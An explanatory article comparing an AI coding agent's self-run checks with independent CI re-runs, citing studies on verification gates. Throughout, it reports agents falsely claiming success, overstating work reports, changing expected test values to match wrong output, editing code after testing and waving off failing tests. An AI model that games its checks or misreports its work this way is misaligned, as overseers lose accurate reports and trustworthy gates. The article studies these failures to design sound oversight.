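# Who should run the checks on an AI agent's code: the agent or an independent system?

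## What does a verification gate check, and who can run the checks?

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands in a loop until it judges a programming task done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. When the agent reports that its work is ready, a team has to decide whether to let the work into the product. Many teams use a gate, a point in the workflow that a change may pass only if stated checks succeed. Often the agent has already run the same checks on its own machine, and the team can accept those results or have a separate system rerun the checks. The choice depends on what a check can show and on how much of the checking the agent controls.

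### How an agent works through a task

The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the commands it requests and decides when it may stop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex. The harness sends the user's request to the model. If the model asks to run a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model sends a message without requesting a tool. Bolin describes the work at that point as complete "from the agent's perspective", but the stopping rule doesn't require any tests to have run.

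Anthropic's *Agent loop* traces a short session in which a user wants the failing tests for one file fixed. The model runs the project's tests and gets three failures. It reads the code and the tests, edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The last turn is only a message telling the user about the fix and the passing tests. Both test runs are the agent's own checks, because the model chose to start them. It might have chosen differently, since the model selects its tools based on the prompt and what it learns along the way, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

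A test is a short program that runs part of the product and compares the result with the expected one. A build turns source code into a running program, which Fowler's *Continuous Integration* (2024) describes as compiling, moving files around and loading database schemas. A linter reads the code without running it and reports poor practices or departures from the team's format.

Each of these commands returns a number called an exit code when it finishes. Zero means success and any other number means failure. Packt's *Using exit codes* explains that GitHub, the code-hosting service, turns a zero into the status "success" and any other number into "failed". Exit codes make automatic gates possible because another program can act on the number without interpreting the command's output. But they carry very little information. A zero from a test command usually means that none of the tests that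 ran failed. It doesn't indicate how many ran or whether they tested the right thing.

### From a commit to a verdict

A commit is a recorded version of the project's files. Programmers push commits to a shared repository, which means copying them there. They then open a pull request, which proposes merging the commits into the main version and shows reviewers what would change.

Continuous integration (CI) began as a working practice in which everyone on a team merges their changes at least daily and an automated build checks each merge. The name also refers to the separate system that builds and tests each submitted change in a fresh environment. On GitHub, a push or a new pull request can trigger a run, and GitHub executes the steps of each job in order on one machine, called the runner. According to KodeKloud's training notes, a typical job on a GitHub-hosted runner gets a clean virtual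 machine, copies the submitted code onto it, installs the project's dependencies (the outside libraries the code needs) and starts the tests. GitHub shows the job's status beside the commit as pending, passing or failing, as *About status checks* describes.

A failing check blocks a merge only if an administrator has protected the branch and listed that check as required, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*.

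Teams ran checks twice in this way long before coding agents existed. One reason is that code can behave differently on different machines. Shore, in *The Art of Agile Development*, recommends using a spare machine to make sure that code which works on its author's computer will work on anybody's. The other reason is that the author may not have run the checks at all. *Continuous Integration (CI)*, a page on the team programming reference site Trunk Based Development, describes a build script that developers run before they submit their work, but notes that there is no guarantee they did. Fowler expects the second build to agree with the first almost every time, but "rare is not the same as never". Both reasons also apply to agents, though each problem may occur more or less often, and how often has to be measured.

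### Feedback and admission

A check can serve as feedback, which helps the agent fix the code, or as admission, which determines whether the change may proceed. The three failures in the login session were feedback. If the same tests had failed in CI on a protected branch, they would have blocked the merge. The test code would be the same in both places, and Trunk Based Development describes a build script that the CI service follows too.

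*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, makes a related distinction between verifiers and a wider class of feedback that informs without blocking. A verifier returns a pass or fail verdict suitable for blocking, as tests, type checks and linters do. The wider class includes review comments and production incidents. A test counts as a verifier because its verdict could be used to block, but whether a given test run actually blocks anything depends on where the team has put it.

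Feedback and admission have different requirements. An agent may need feedback dozens of times in a task, so speed and readable error messages matter, but a misleading result may waste only one turn. For admission, a bare pass or fail is enough, but it has to apply to the exact version that will merge and come from a source the team has reason to trust. A slow test suite on a clean machine may therefore work well for admission and be nearly useless as feedback.

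A gate on stopping, which controls when the agent may report completion, lies between the two. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, describes several ways to enforce the same check, some stricter than others. A user can request the check in the prompt, set it as a goal that a separate evaluator examines after every turn, or attach it to a script that keeps the agent working until the check passes. None of these methods controls what enters the main version of the product, so a team that uses the strictest one still has to decide what to admit.

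If an agent gets good feedback while it works, its changes should pass the verification gate with little trouble. In its course material, Anthropic proposes measuring an agent's feedback loop by the share of its changes that pass CI on the first attempt.

### Three kinds of independence

People may call a check "independent" because the agent doesn't run it, didn't write it, or doesn't decide on its result. A team can have one of these kinds of independence without the others.

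CI runs the checks independently of the agent, on a machine outside the agent's session, and records the exit codes itself. But it runs whatever tests the commit contains, and if the agent wrote those tests, its understanding of the task shaped both the code and the tests. Gorinova and colleagues give an example from their own system, NS2, in which the agent writes and maintains the lint rules that constrain it.

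For bug fixes, Anthropic's course material recommends that the agent first write a test that reproduces the bug. The engineer confirms that the test fails for the expected reason and commits it, and a script then blocks edits to test files while the agent repairs the code. The agent runs the test itself, on its own machine, but cannot weaken it to suit the repair. The engineer's confirmation provides some of the independence that a separate test author would.

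The decision is easy to overlook because it is usually made on a settings page. On GitHub, administrators can by default merge code even if a required check has failed. According to GitHub's *Status checks*, a skipped job counts as a success, even if the check is required. Anyone with write permission to a repository, including an agent, can also set the state of any status check. To prevent this, a team can have GitHub accept a required check only from one named application. Without that setting, a team may run its checks on an independent system and still leave the agent able to set the result.

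### Five arrangements, and one payment

Suppose that an online shop asks an agent to make sure that a retried payment is charged only once. Shops often need this because a customer's connection can drop before the payment confirmation arrives, and the browser then sends the request again. The agent has the browser attach an identifier to each payment. When a request arrives with an identifier that the shop has already processed, the shop returns the earlier result without charging the card. The agent also writes a test that sends the same request twice and checks that there is only one charge, and the test passes.

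Three faults could still be in the work:

- **A late edit.** After the last test run the agent tidies the code and accidentally removes the line that stores the identifier. Every retry now produces a second charge.
- **A local dependency.** The agent installed a library for storing identifiers during the session but never added it to the project's list of dependencies. The code works only on the agent's machine.
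- **A misreading.** The shop also meant the customer who sees an error message and presses "Pay" again. That creates a new identifier, so the shop charges the card twice.

| Arrangement | Late edit | Local dependency | Misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses to run the tests | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness runs the tests when the agent stops | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| CI runs the tests on the submitted commit | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
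| A second agent writes and runs new checks | Exposed, if it tests the final version | Exposed on a clean machine, or by reading the change | Possibly exposed |
| A person decides | Easy to miss by reading alone | Easy to miss by reading alone | Exposed, if the person knows what the shop meant |

**The model chooses.** According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude stops in this arrangement when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. One more test run would have exposed the late edit, but the model did not run one. A written instruction to run the tests and paste the output before reporting completion makes it more likely that the model will catch such an edit, but the pasted output can be genuine and still describe the version before the edit. More runs would not expose the other two faults, because the library is always present on this machine and the test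 is based on the agent's own reading of the request.

**The harness runs the check.** Claude Code does this through hooks, which are scripts that the harness runs at fixed points whether or not the model calls them. A "Stop" hook runs when the agent tries to finish, so it runs after the late edit. The payment test fails, so the hook blocks the stop and sends the error message to the agent, which continues working.

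According to Anthropic's hooks reference, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the agent from finishing, but one that exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, does not. A hook that merely passes on a 1 from the test command therefore lets the agent finish with a failing test. Claude Code also overrides the hook and ends the turn after eight consecutive blocks. Hooks run in Claude Code's own environment, where the library is present, so they would not catch the missing dependency.

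**CI runs the check on the submitted commit.** The commit contains the late edit, so the payment test fails there too. The clean machine installs only the libraries on the project's list, so the code stops with an error when it tries to load the missing one. A team that hosts its own runners will catch this fault only if it clears them between jobs, since a leftover library would hide it again. CI doesn't catch the misreading, because the agent's test sends the same identifier twice and the shop charges once. Unless somebody else had already written a test for the second press of "Pay", CI reports success on code that charges customers twice.

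**A second agent writes and runs new checks.** Anthropic recommends a reviewer with a fresh context, meaning a new model session that has not seen the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. The reviewer sees only the change and the criteria that the user supplies. If the user supplies the first agent's plan, the reviewer receives the misreading too. If the user supplies the shop's original sentence, the reviewer may think of the customer who presses "Pay" again, write a test for that case and find two charges. But it may also misread the sentence as the first agent did.

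A reviewer that runs the code on the first agent's machine has the undeclared library too, so the run won't reveal that it is missing from the dependency list, although the reviewer could notice this by reading the code. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound. A team that blocks on every finding will therefore reject correct changes.

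**A person decides.** The person can make the decision without running any checks. In Anthropic's scheme, the code's owner reviews a pull request that already has the test output attached, so they can concentrate on intent and risk. The misreading is a fault of intent, and someone who knows the shop's customers can look for it by asking what happens when a customer presses "Pay" a second time, or by trying it. Reading the code is a poor way to find the other two faults, which is a reason to run the automatic checks before the person's review. Companies differ in how they combine automatic checks with human review.

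A person's attention also wears out. Anthropic writes that after the tenth permission prompt from Claude Code, "you're not really reviewing anymore", and reviewers are probably no more careful with their tenth pull request of the day. An agent can also push a new commit after the reviewer has approved. GitHub can automatically dismiss an approval when a later push alters the change the reviewer saw, but the team has to turn that option on.

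## How far can an agent's own checks be trusted?

An agent's own checks give it quick feedback and can also cover things that no fixed test suite contains. The programmer Simon Willison warns in *Agentic manual testing* that code can pass every test and still crash the server on startup or leave out an important part of the screen. He therefore has agents use the software as well as test it. For a Python library, the agent can write a one-line program that calls a function with unusual input. For a web service, it can send requests from the command line. Willison finds that an agent told to "explore" a new service quickly tries many parts of it. For a web page, the agent can operate a real browser, take screenshots and look at them.

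An agent exploring the shop's checkout page this way might press "Pay" twice and find the second charge. When the agent finds a fault by exploring, Willison has it add a permanent test for that fault, which CI can run on every later change.

Willison gives no counts, but Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, measured how much running its code helps a model. Their 17 tasks came from finite element analysis, an engineering method that computes how a structure deforms by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each task five times by writing a program in a single reply, without running it, and five times in each of two harnesses that let them run and revise their code. On average across the six models, 59.0% of programs were correct with a single reply, 69.6% with a minimal harness that the researchers wrote, and 63.1% with OpenHands,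 a general-purpose harness.

The gain varied a lot between models. In the minimal harness, DeepSeek V4 Flash went from 32.9% to 65.9%, but GPT-5.6 Luna only went from 54.1% to 57.6%. Of the 102 pairs of model and task, 12 had fewer successes in the minimal harness than in a single reply. In OpenHands, 18 pairs did worse than in a single reply, partly because 83 of the 510 runs there reached their text or time limit. With five attempts per pair, some of the changes in both directions are probably due to chance.

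### How often agents catch their own mistakes

Running code helps on average, but a team deciding whether to accept an agent's code needs to know whether to believe a particular pass. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared what agents' checks showed with whether the solution was correct at that moment. They ran ten models on the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1, which are done by typing commands in a terminal, and repeated every task three times. All ten models used the same simple harness, whose standard prompt doesn't tell the model to test its work.

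Three language models then read the record of each run, marked the point where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether later checks exposed an error. The researchers replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests on the result. The replay worked in 98% of the cases they tried.

One task was to finish a proof that addition gives the same result in either order, written in Coq, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The model GLM-5.2 wrote a full proof and compiled it, and the compiler reported an error on line 13. The model rewrote that step, recompiled the file without errors and stopped. The first version failed the official tests and the last one passed, so this run counts as a detected error and a successful repair.

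Luo and colleagues computed seven measures from such records. In the table, "first solution" means the first complete one, before any repair.

| Measure | Definition | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Share of first solutions that the agent checked at all | 99.53% | 98.05–100% |
| Usable result | Share of those checks that gave a usable result | 99.36% | 98.78–100% |
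| Error detection | Share of wrong first solutions in which the checks exposed an error | 61.43% | 48.92–71.53% |
| Correct pass | Share of correct first solutions that passed the checks | 90.25% | 86.75–93.11% |
| Reliability of an error | Share of solutions with an exposed error that were really wrong | 92.65% | 85.48–98.69% |
| Reliability of a pass | Share of passed solutions that were really correct | 51.52% | 29.75–67.32% |
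| Repair | Share of detected errors after which the final solution was correct | 49.36% | 23.65–75.68% |

The agents almost always checked their work, but the checks they chose passed nearly four in ten wrong solutions. A wrong change that passes a check is called a missed fault. The agents' work after the first solution still raised accuracy by 25.4 points, from 31.93% to 57.34%.

Stronger models did not find a larger share of their own mistakes. GPT-5.5 got 49.24% of its first solutions right, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, got only 12.02% right. But GPT-5.5's checks exposed 49.60% of its wrong solutions, compared with 69.75% for Qwen3.5-9B. A likely reason is that a strong model makes fewer obvious mistakes, so the ones left are harder to find. GPT-5.5 was much better at repair, fixing 75.46% of the errors it detected, compared with 23.65% for Qwen3.5-9B.

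The scoring rules skew these figures in different directions. Luo and colleagues scored only the first round of checks, up to the first repair, and later rounds can catch more. By this first-round measure, GPT-5.5 would produce about 51 wrong first solutions in 100 tasks, expose errors in 25 of them and repair 19. Its accuracy actually rose by 29 points, so about a third of the gain must have come from faults that the first round missed.

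On the other hand, the rules count an error as detected if it was visible in a command's output, even if the agent overlooked it. They also count a narrow check as a pass, so an agent that only confirmed that a file existed gets the same label as one that ran the program. The labels are also imperfect. On 20 runs that people had checked, the best of the three judging models matched the human labels 86.67% of the time.

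Training can improve how well a model checks and repairs its first solution. Luo and colleagues had a stronger model take over from three small models after their first solutions, then trained the small models on the stronger model's checks and repairs. The small models' benchmark scores rose by 9.74 to 16.85 points, partly because their first solutions also improved.

### What a pass is worth

The 51.52% figure comes from a benchmark on which most first solutions were wrong. A team whose agent is usually right will see a much higher figure, even if the checks are no better. The difference can be calculated with Bayes' rule from how often the agent is right and how well its checks tell correct code from incorrect code.

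Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's first solutions is correct. By the averages above, 90.25% of the correct solutions pass the agent's checks. So do 38.57% of the wrong ones, which is what remains after the 61.43% in which the checks exposed an error. The chance that a passed solution is correct is then

P(correct | pass) = 0.9025*p* ÷ (0.9025*p* + 0.3857(1 − *p*))

If 30% of first solutions are correct, then out of 100 solutions, about 27 correct ones and 27 wrong ones pass, so a solution that passes has a 50% chance of being correct. If 90% are correct, about 81 correct solutions and only 4 wrong ones pass, and that chance rises to about 95%.

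The same averages show how reliably a failed check indicates incorrect code, if the 9.75% of correct solutions that did not pass all count as false rejections (correct changes that a check fails).

| First solutions that are correct | Chance that a passed solution is correct | Chance that a failed solution is really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 86% |
| 70% | 85% | 73% |
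| 90% | 95% | 41% |

The confidence in the bottom row comes mostly from the agent's record rather than the check. A team that accepted every solution regardless of the check would already be right 90% of the time. A pass does lower the chance that a solution is wrong from 10% to about 5%, which may be well worth having.

The last column shows that when an agent is right 90% of the time, most of the errors its checks report would be false alarms. An agent that tries to fix correct code in response can break it.

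These figures are approximate because they use averages over ten quite different models and treat the few checks without a usable result as if they had given one. At the average first-solution accuracy of 31.93%, the formula gives 52.3%, close to the 51.52% that Luo and colleagues measured. The bottom row is less certain, because no model in the study got even half of its first solutions right and nobody knows whether the detection rate would be the same at 90% accuracy. Using GPT-5.5's own, lower detection rate changes the 95% only to 94%. A false-alarm rate below the average would raise the 41%.

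### Passing tests at the end of a task

A team deciding whether to accept a change usually sees the agent's last test run, not its first. The last run is weaker evidence that the code is correct, because an agent that keeps editing until its tests pass will end with passing tests whether or not the code is correct. By then, the agent has removed most of the faults its tests can detect and left in any that they miss.

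*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured final test runs with newer models. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, worked on 73 tasks, each of which builds up one software feature in two to ten stages. The researchers scored every stage with hidden tests, which the agents could neither see nor change, and did not tell the agents the results.

The agent's last test run passed in 73.8% of stages. Of those stages, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages, a difference of about two points. For Claude Opus 5.5, the most successful agent, 68.6% of the stages that ended on a passing test were correct, compared with 68.1% of those that ended on a failing test.

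Faults inherited from earlier stages explain some of the wrong passes, but they can't explain why a pass says so little about whether the code is correct. When the preceding stage was correct, 71.3% of passing test runs were followed by success on the hidden tests, compared with a success rate of 70.2% for all stages that followed a correct one. The hidden tests also seem to have been fair. The first author examined 60 stages in which the agent's checks covered every stated criterion and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34, the specification stated the expected behaviour outright, in 12 it followed from the specification, and in 14 it followed from the code the agent had started with.

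How much the agent's tests covered was a somewhat better guide to correctness than whether they passed. When the checks exercised all the acceptance criteria, 54.9% of stages were correct, compared with 42.1% when they exercised only some. A team reading an agent's test output may therefore learn more from the list of what the agent tested than from the passing result.

In 367 stages, the agent stopped while a test was still failing. In 321 of these, it said the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed before it. The agent could have checked whether the failure was already there by running the same test on the original code, but it did so in only 23 of the 321 stages. Of all the stages that ended on a failing test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests, so blocking every one would have rejected a good deal of working code. Accepting the agent's explanation would have let through more faulty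 code than working code.

### Why the checks miss faults

Hamdi and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the agents' checks in all 249 runs of their engineering study where an agent submitted a finished program that then failed the independent evaluation. Every one of these agents had checked its work in some way. Three language models labelled the weaknesses, and a run could have several.

| Weakness | Runs (of 249) | Example |
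|---|---|---|
| Tests covered too few situations | 182 (73.1%) | GPT-5.6 Sol tried its program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape |
| Checks were too general | 175 (70.3%) | GLM-5.2 relied on properties such as the symmetry of a matrix, which a wrong program can also have |
| Code and check shared an error | 71 (28.5%) | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to calculate the expected results |
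| Agent adjusted the test to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Agent edited the code after its last test | 15 (6.0%) | GPT-5.6 Luna changed a formula after the tests had passed, and the new version gave impossible negative values |
| Test allowed too large an error | 11 (4.4%) | GPT-5.6 Luna accepted deviations larger than the expected answer, so a result of zero would have passed |

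The two largest groups overlap in 137 runs. In a typical failure, the agent tried one or two easy cases and then looked only for signs that the answer was plausible. More thorough checking by the same agent could have exposed many of these faults, but it would have helped less in the 71 runs where the code and the check shared an error, such as the misreading in the payment example.

The 15 untested edits are the same kind of failure as the late edit in the payment example, and they are much easier to prevent. Fourteen of them happened in the researchers' minimal harness. It accepted a submission only if the agent's most recent run had ended with exit code 0, but it did not check that the submitted program was the one that had run. An agent could test one version, change it and submit the changed version without running it.

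Untested final versions also turned up in *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents. Six final reports on newly built agents contained claims that the record of the work contradicted, and four of those six contained assurances about code that had never run in its final form.

The table covers only runs that the researchers selected because they had failed, so its percentages don't measure how often agents fail. In the full experiment, the agents made 1,020 attempts and completed 926, of which 249 failed. That is a failure rate of about 27% on these tasks and with these six models.

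The percentages also don't show how dangerous each weakness is. Thin tests appeared in 73.1% of the failures, but nobody labelled the 677 successes. If 73.1% of those also had thin tests, then thin tests didn't make failure any more likely. That seems improbable, but we can't rule it out from this sample. Similarly, the 6.0% for untested edits doesn't measure how much of their work agents leave untested, because they may have made many more late edits that happened to do no harm.

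The labels also involve a lot of judgement. The three models agreed completely on 104 of the 249 runs, and a fourth model decided the other 145.

### The agent's report of its checks

A team may read only the agent's closing message and not the test output. The message can claim more than the checks support, even when every test result in it is true. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorts unfaithful claims by type and finds that 235 of them (69.3%) overstate how far the task has succeeded. In one case the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done", but the work never reached the pull request. The agent had pushed to a new branch of the main repository, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy.

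Another 56 of the 235 claims rest on checks too narrow to support them. One agent said a program would start without hanging, although its test had not used the program's actual services.

A model's opinion of finished code is even less reliable when it hasn't run the code. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks. A separate session of the same model, which could read the code but not run it, then estimated the probability that each finished change was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but its actual success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

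The models' estimates barely separated good changes from bad ones, so a team could not correct for the overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount. Given one correct and one wrong change, the models gave the correct one the higher estimate between 51% and 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reviewers asked to look for bugs were less overconfident, but they still gave 45% of the wrong changes at least a 70% chance of being correct, compared with 72% under the ordinary request. All three models are now several generations old, so the exact numbers have probably shifted.

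Agents' admissions of failure have been more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, agents admitted in 21 final reports that the work was incomplete or had failed, and the record contradicted none of them. In all nine of the unsupported reports, the agent claimed to have finished. Thirty reports are a small sample, but a team loses little by believing an agent that says its work isn't finished, and it can send the task back without running the tests again.

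## What does running the same checks again on an independent system catch?

When CI reruns an agent's checks, the result can change only if something else differs between the two runs, such as the code, the machine, the installed libraries or the list of checks. The exception is a flaky test, which can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code.

### The steps of a re-run

Suppose the online shop's agent has reported that its payment test passes. CI then goes through six steps.

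1. Fetch the exact commit. CI copies the version that the agent submitted and nothing else from the agent's machine. This exposes a file that the agent forgot to commit, or work that it pushed to the wrong branch. It also brings in the late edit.
2. Build a clean environment. A new virtual machine has none of the leftover files, changed settings or running services that the agent may have accumulated during its session. Code that relies on them fails.
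3. Install the declared dependencies. This exposes the shop's missing library. The project's list of dependencies should also fix each library's version. Otherwise CI may install a newer release than the agent tested, and a failure may have nothing to do with the change. Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues (2026), in *Below the Stopwatch*, avoided this problem when they rebuilt agents' pull requests by freezing the dependencies at the date of each request.
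4. Take the test command from protected configuration. The agent may have run only its own payment test, while the team's command runs the whole test suite, the linter and the build. This step exposes any check that the agent skipped.
5. Run the command. A test may now fail that the agent never ran, or that it saw fail and disregarded.
6. Record the exit code. CI stores the number beside the commit, so the result no longer depends on what the agent wrote in its closing message.

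The fourth step needs protection because the CI configuration is usually a file in the same repository as the code. Ghaleb (2026), in *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, found that about 7% of agents' pull requests (2,383 of 33,580) changed such a file. CI runs succeeded about equally often with and without these changes (75.6% and 74.9%). These rates don't suggest that agents routinely loosen the checks, but Ghaleb didn't examine how each edit affected them.

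The sixth step can also mislead, because if a script ignores a failed test and ends with a command that succeeds, CI records an exit code of zero, meaning success. *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows* (Shah, Habib and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on such "silent failures" in industrial CI.

A team also has to decide what to combine the commit with before testing it. Suppose another programmer renames the function that charges the card while the agent is working. The agent's commit and the main version each pass their tests, but they don't work together. CI exposes the conflict only if it merges the commit with the current main version before testing. Sehgal and colleagues left other people's changes out because they wanted to measure the effect of each change by itself, so they compared each one with the point where its branch had left the main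 version. A gate has to include other people's changes because they will be in the code after the merge.

The same study gives a rough idea of how often an independent check contradicts an agent. A Claude Code agent had to build a project as it stood before and after a pull request and write a program that exercised the changed code in both versions. The harness then ran that program. The program passed in 91 of 150 jobs, and in another 16 the agent reported success but the harness's check failed. If the agent also reported success in all 91 passing jobs, about 15% of its success reports were wrong. Some of the 16 programs may have run without crashing but broken one of the harness's other rules, which required the program to work without a network and, for most pull requests, to run at least 80% of the changed lines.

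### Which failures survive a second run

| Failure | Would the same tests, run again, catch it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success without running the tests | Yes, if the code fails them | If the code passes, the report was unfounded but did no harm |
| The agent edits the code after testing | Yes, if a test covers the edited part | CI has to test the final commit |
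| The code needs a library that only the agent's machine has | Yes | CI has to start from a clean machine |
| The agent skips one of the team's checks | Yes | The list of checks has to come from configuration that the agent can't change |
| The change conflicts with the current main version | Sometimes | CI has to merge the two before testing, and a test has to cover the conflict |
| The test is too weak to expose the fault | No | The test passes again for the same reason |
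| The agent misreads the request | No | The code and the agent's test share the misreading |

Running the same checks on an independent system doesn't catch a weak test, because the test passes there too. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, examined pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. In 17 of 28 merged ones, the tests in the pull request also passed on the old code. A test that checks existing behaviour should pass on both versions, since a speed-up shouldn't change what the program does, but it is no evidence of a speed-up, however often CI runs it. When the researchers measured 30 merged changes themselves, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse.

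Sound tests can also leave out something the team wanted. In *SWE-Gate* (2026), four models wrote 644 patches that passed the tests for the reported problem, but 221 of them (34.3%) failed separate tests of requirements from code review. Rerunning the first tests would not have caught any of the 221.

Even running the right test file helps only to a limited extent. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) looked at the first passing test in 893 runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that the hidden tests belonged to, and 72% of those patches passed the hidden tests. When the agent had run other tests from the project, 60% of the patches passed them.

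Re-running the agent's tests would miss all of these faults. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark in which ten models handled successive requests for changes to software, gives a rough idea of how common such faults are. Of the wrong solutions that the models submitted on their first attempts, 59% followed a clean test run on the agent's machine, ranging from 47% to 77% across models. The same tests would have passed again unless the local environment had hidden the fault. Re-running them could therefore catch at most about 41% of the wrong solutions, and probably less, because some agents in that group may have run no test that could fail. In a separate sample of 300 wrong solutions, the agent's own output still showed a failing test in at least 43. A gate that read the exit code would have stopped those if the test belonged to the team's suite.

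### How often agents falsely report success

Running the checks again is most obviously useful when an agent says it has finished but hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured these false claims on two benchmarks, neither of which involves repairing software. In one, tau2-bench, agents act as customer-service staff for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. An agent might tell a customer that it has paid a refund when the database doesn't contain one. The benchmark's programs compare the final database with the correct one, so the score doesn't depend on what the agent claims.

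Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 tau2-bench runs. In 616 of the failures (35.6%), the agent claimed success in its closing message. In 753, it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the task over, and the other 361 were ambiguous. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

These are shares of failures. How often a success report is false also depends on how often the agent succeeds, as it did for passing checks. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, the share of false claims among all claims was

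616 ÷ (616 + 8,146) = 7.0%

Counting the ambiguous cases as false claims would raise it to 10.7%.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, which they carry out by writing code. Each agent records "success" or "fail" in a database when it finishes. In 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". Advani left out two agent designs that always recorded success, since their records carried no information. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old. The sample contained only failures, so it can't be used to work out what share of all success reports were false.

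Asking another model to read the agent's messages and actions did not reliably catch false claims of success. Given one false and one true claim from tau2-bench, the best of five judging models rated the false one as more suspect only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The judges tended to take a confident closing message as evidence of success. A simple statistical classifier that Advani trained on the wording of past reports reached about 83% on new tasks, but when it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, half of the flags were false alarms. Checking the database directly, or running the tests in the case of code, avoids the need to guess from the wording.

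The available counts suggest that it is uncommon for coding agents to report success without running tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) counted 288 steps for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, and the agents ran the tests before their closing message in every one. The study still confirmed 13 exaggerated claims. In one, Codex CLI opened its message by saying that it had implemented both functions, then added that its own tests had failed because a package was missing. The opening would have misled anyone who read no further, but a gate that checked the tests' exit code would have caught the failure.

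*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small tasks with a tempting shortcut that made the job look finished when it wasn't. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's terminal agent, each took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 2 of their 12 runs, while most configurations never did. But an agent that did this 5% of the time would have a better than even chance of never doing it in 12 runs.

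More often, the agent has run tests, but not on the version it submitted, as with the 15 untested edits that Hamdi and colleagues found. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the agent called its work verified without running any relevant check after its last edit in 22 of 510 runs (4.3%) with one harness and 32 of 510 (6.3%) with another. Their benchmark deliberately breaks the agent's working environment, so the rates in ordinary work may differ. A re-run tests the submitted version in all these cases, but it exposes a fault only if the last edit broke something that a test covers.

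### Ten Snake games

CircleCI's *We Let an AI Agent Say 'I Passed.' Was It Actually Good?* describes an experiment on whether code that passes on the agent's machine also passes in CI. CircleCI sells CI, so it had an interest in the result. It asked an agent ten times to build the game Snake, with the same model, specification and basic prompt. In five runs, the harness fetched the CI result after every push and added it to the agent's next prompt. In the other five, the agent received no CI results.

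All ten agents finished a playable game and passed their local tests. All five games built with feedback from continuous integration (CI) passed the CI checks, compared with only one of the five built without it. The failures occurred because the agents wrote text in single quotes, but the project's linter required double quotes and the local tests didn't include the linter. In the five runs with feedback, CI failed 12 times in total, and the agents fixed every failure without human help.

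Six of the ten runs succeeded, including all five with feedback. If feedback made no difference, the chance that the six successes would include all five of those runs would be 1 in 42, so luck is an unlikely explanation for this result. But according to CircleCI, the same quotation-mark fault appeared in every run, so the experiment is closer to one fault observed ten times than to ten separate tests of CI. The agents with feedback also did not mark their work as ready until CI passed, so their perfect score is largely a result of that stopping condition.

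Finding the fault didn't require an independent system either. The one agent that succeeded without feedback found the project's own command for correcting lint errors and ran it locally. CircleCI itself suggests adding the lint rules to the prompt or running the linter automatically before each commit. A third group of agents, told to run every check locally and given no access to CI, would have shown how much of the benefit came from running all the checks and how much came from running them on a separate machine. Without that group, the experiment supports running all the project's checks but provides little evidence about who should run them.

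The agents with feedback also wrote more tests, 28 to 37 per game compared with 21 to 28 for the agents without it. CircleCI guesses that agents test more thoroughly when something else will check their work. But the agents with feedback went through more rounds of work, which could explain the extra tests just as well.

### CI results in agents' pull requests

Larger studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Ghaleb examined 99,930 completed CI runs on 31,048 of these pull requests and found that about 75% succeeded. Shah and colleagues used the same dataset but kept only the 61,837 runs that the agents' own pull requests had triggered and that had either succeeded or failed. The two studies rank the agents quite differently:

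| Agent | Successful runs, Ghaleb (CI configuration unchanged) | Successful runs, Shah and colleagues | Runs counted by Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 81% | 77% | 43,852 |
| Cursor | 79% | 72% | 3,031 |
| Claude Code | 72% | 65% | 37 |
| Copilot | 69% | 93% | 14,179 |
| Codex | 64% | 94% | 180 |

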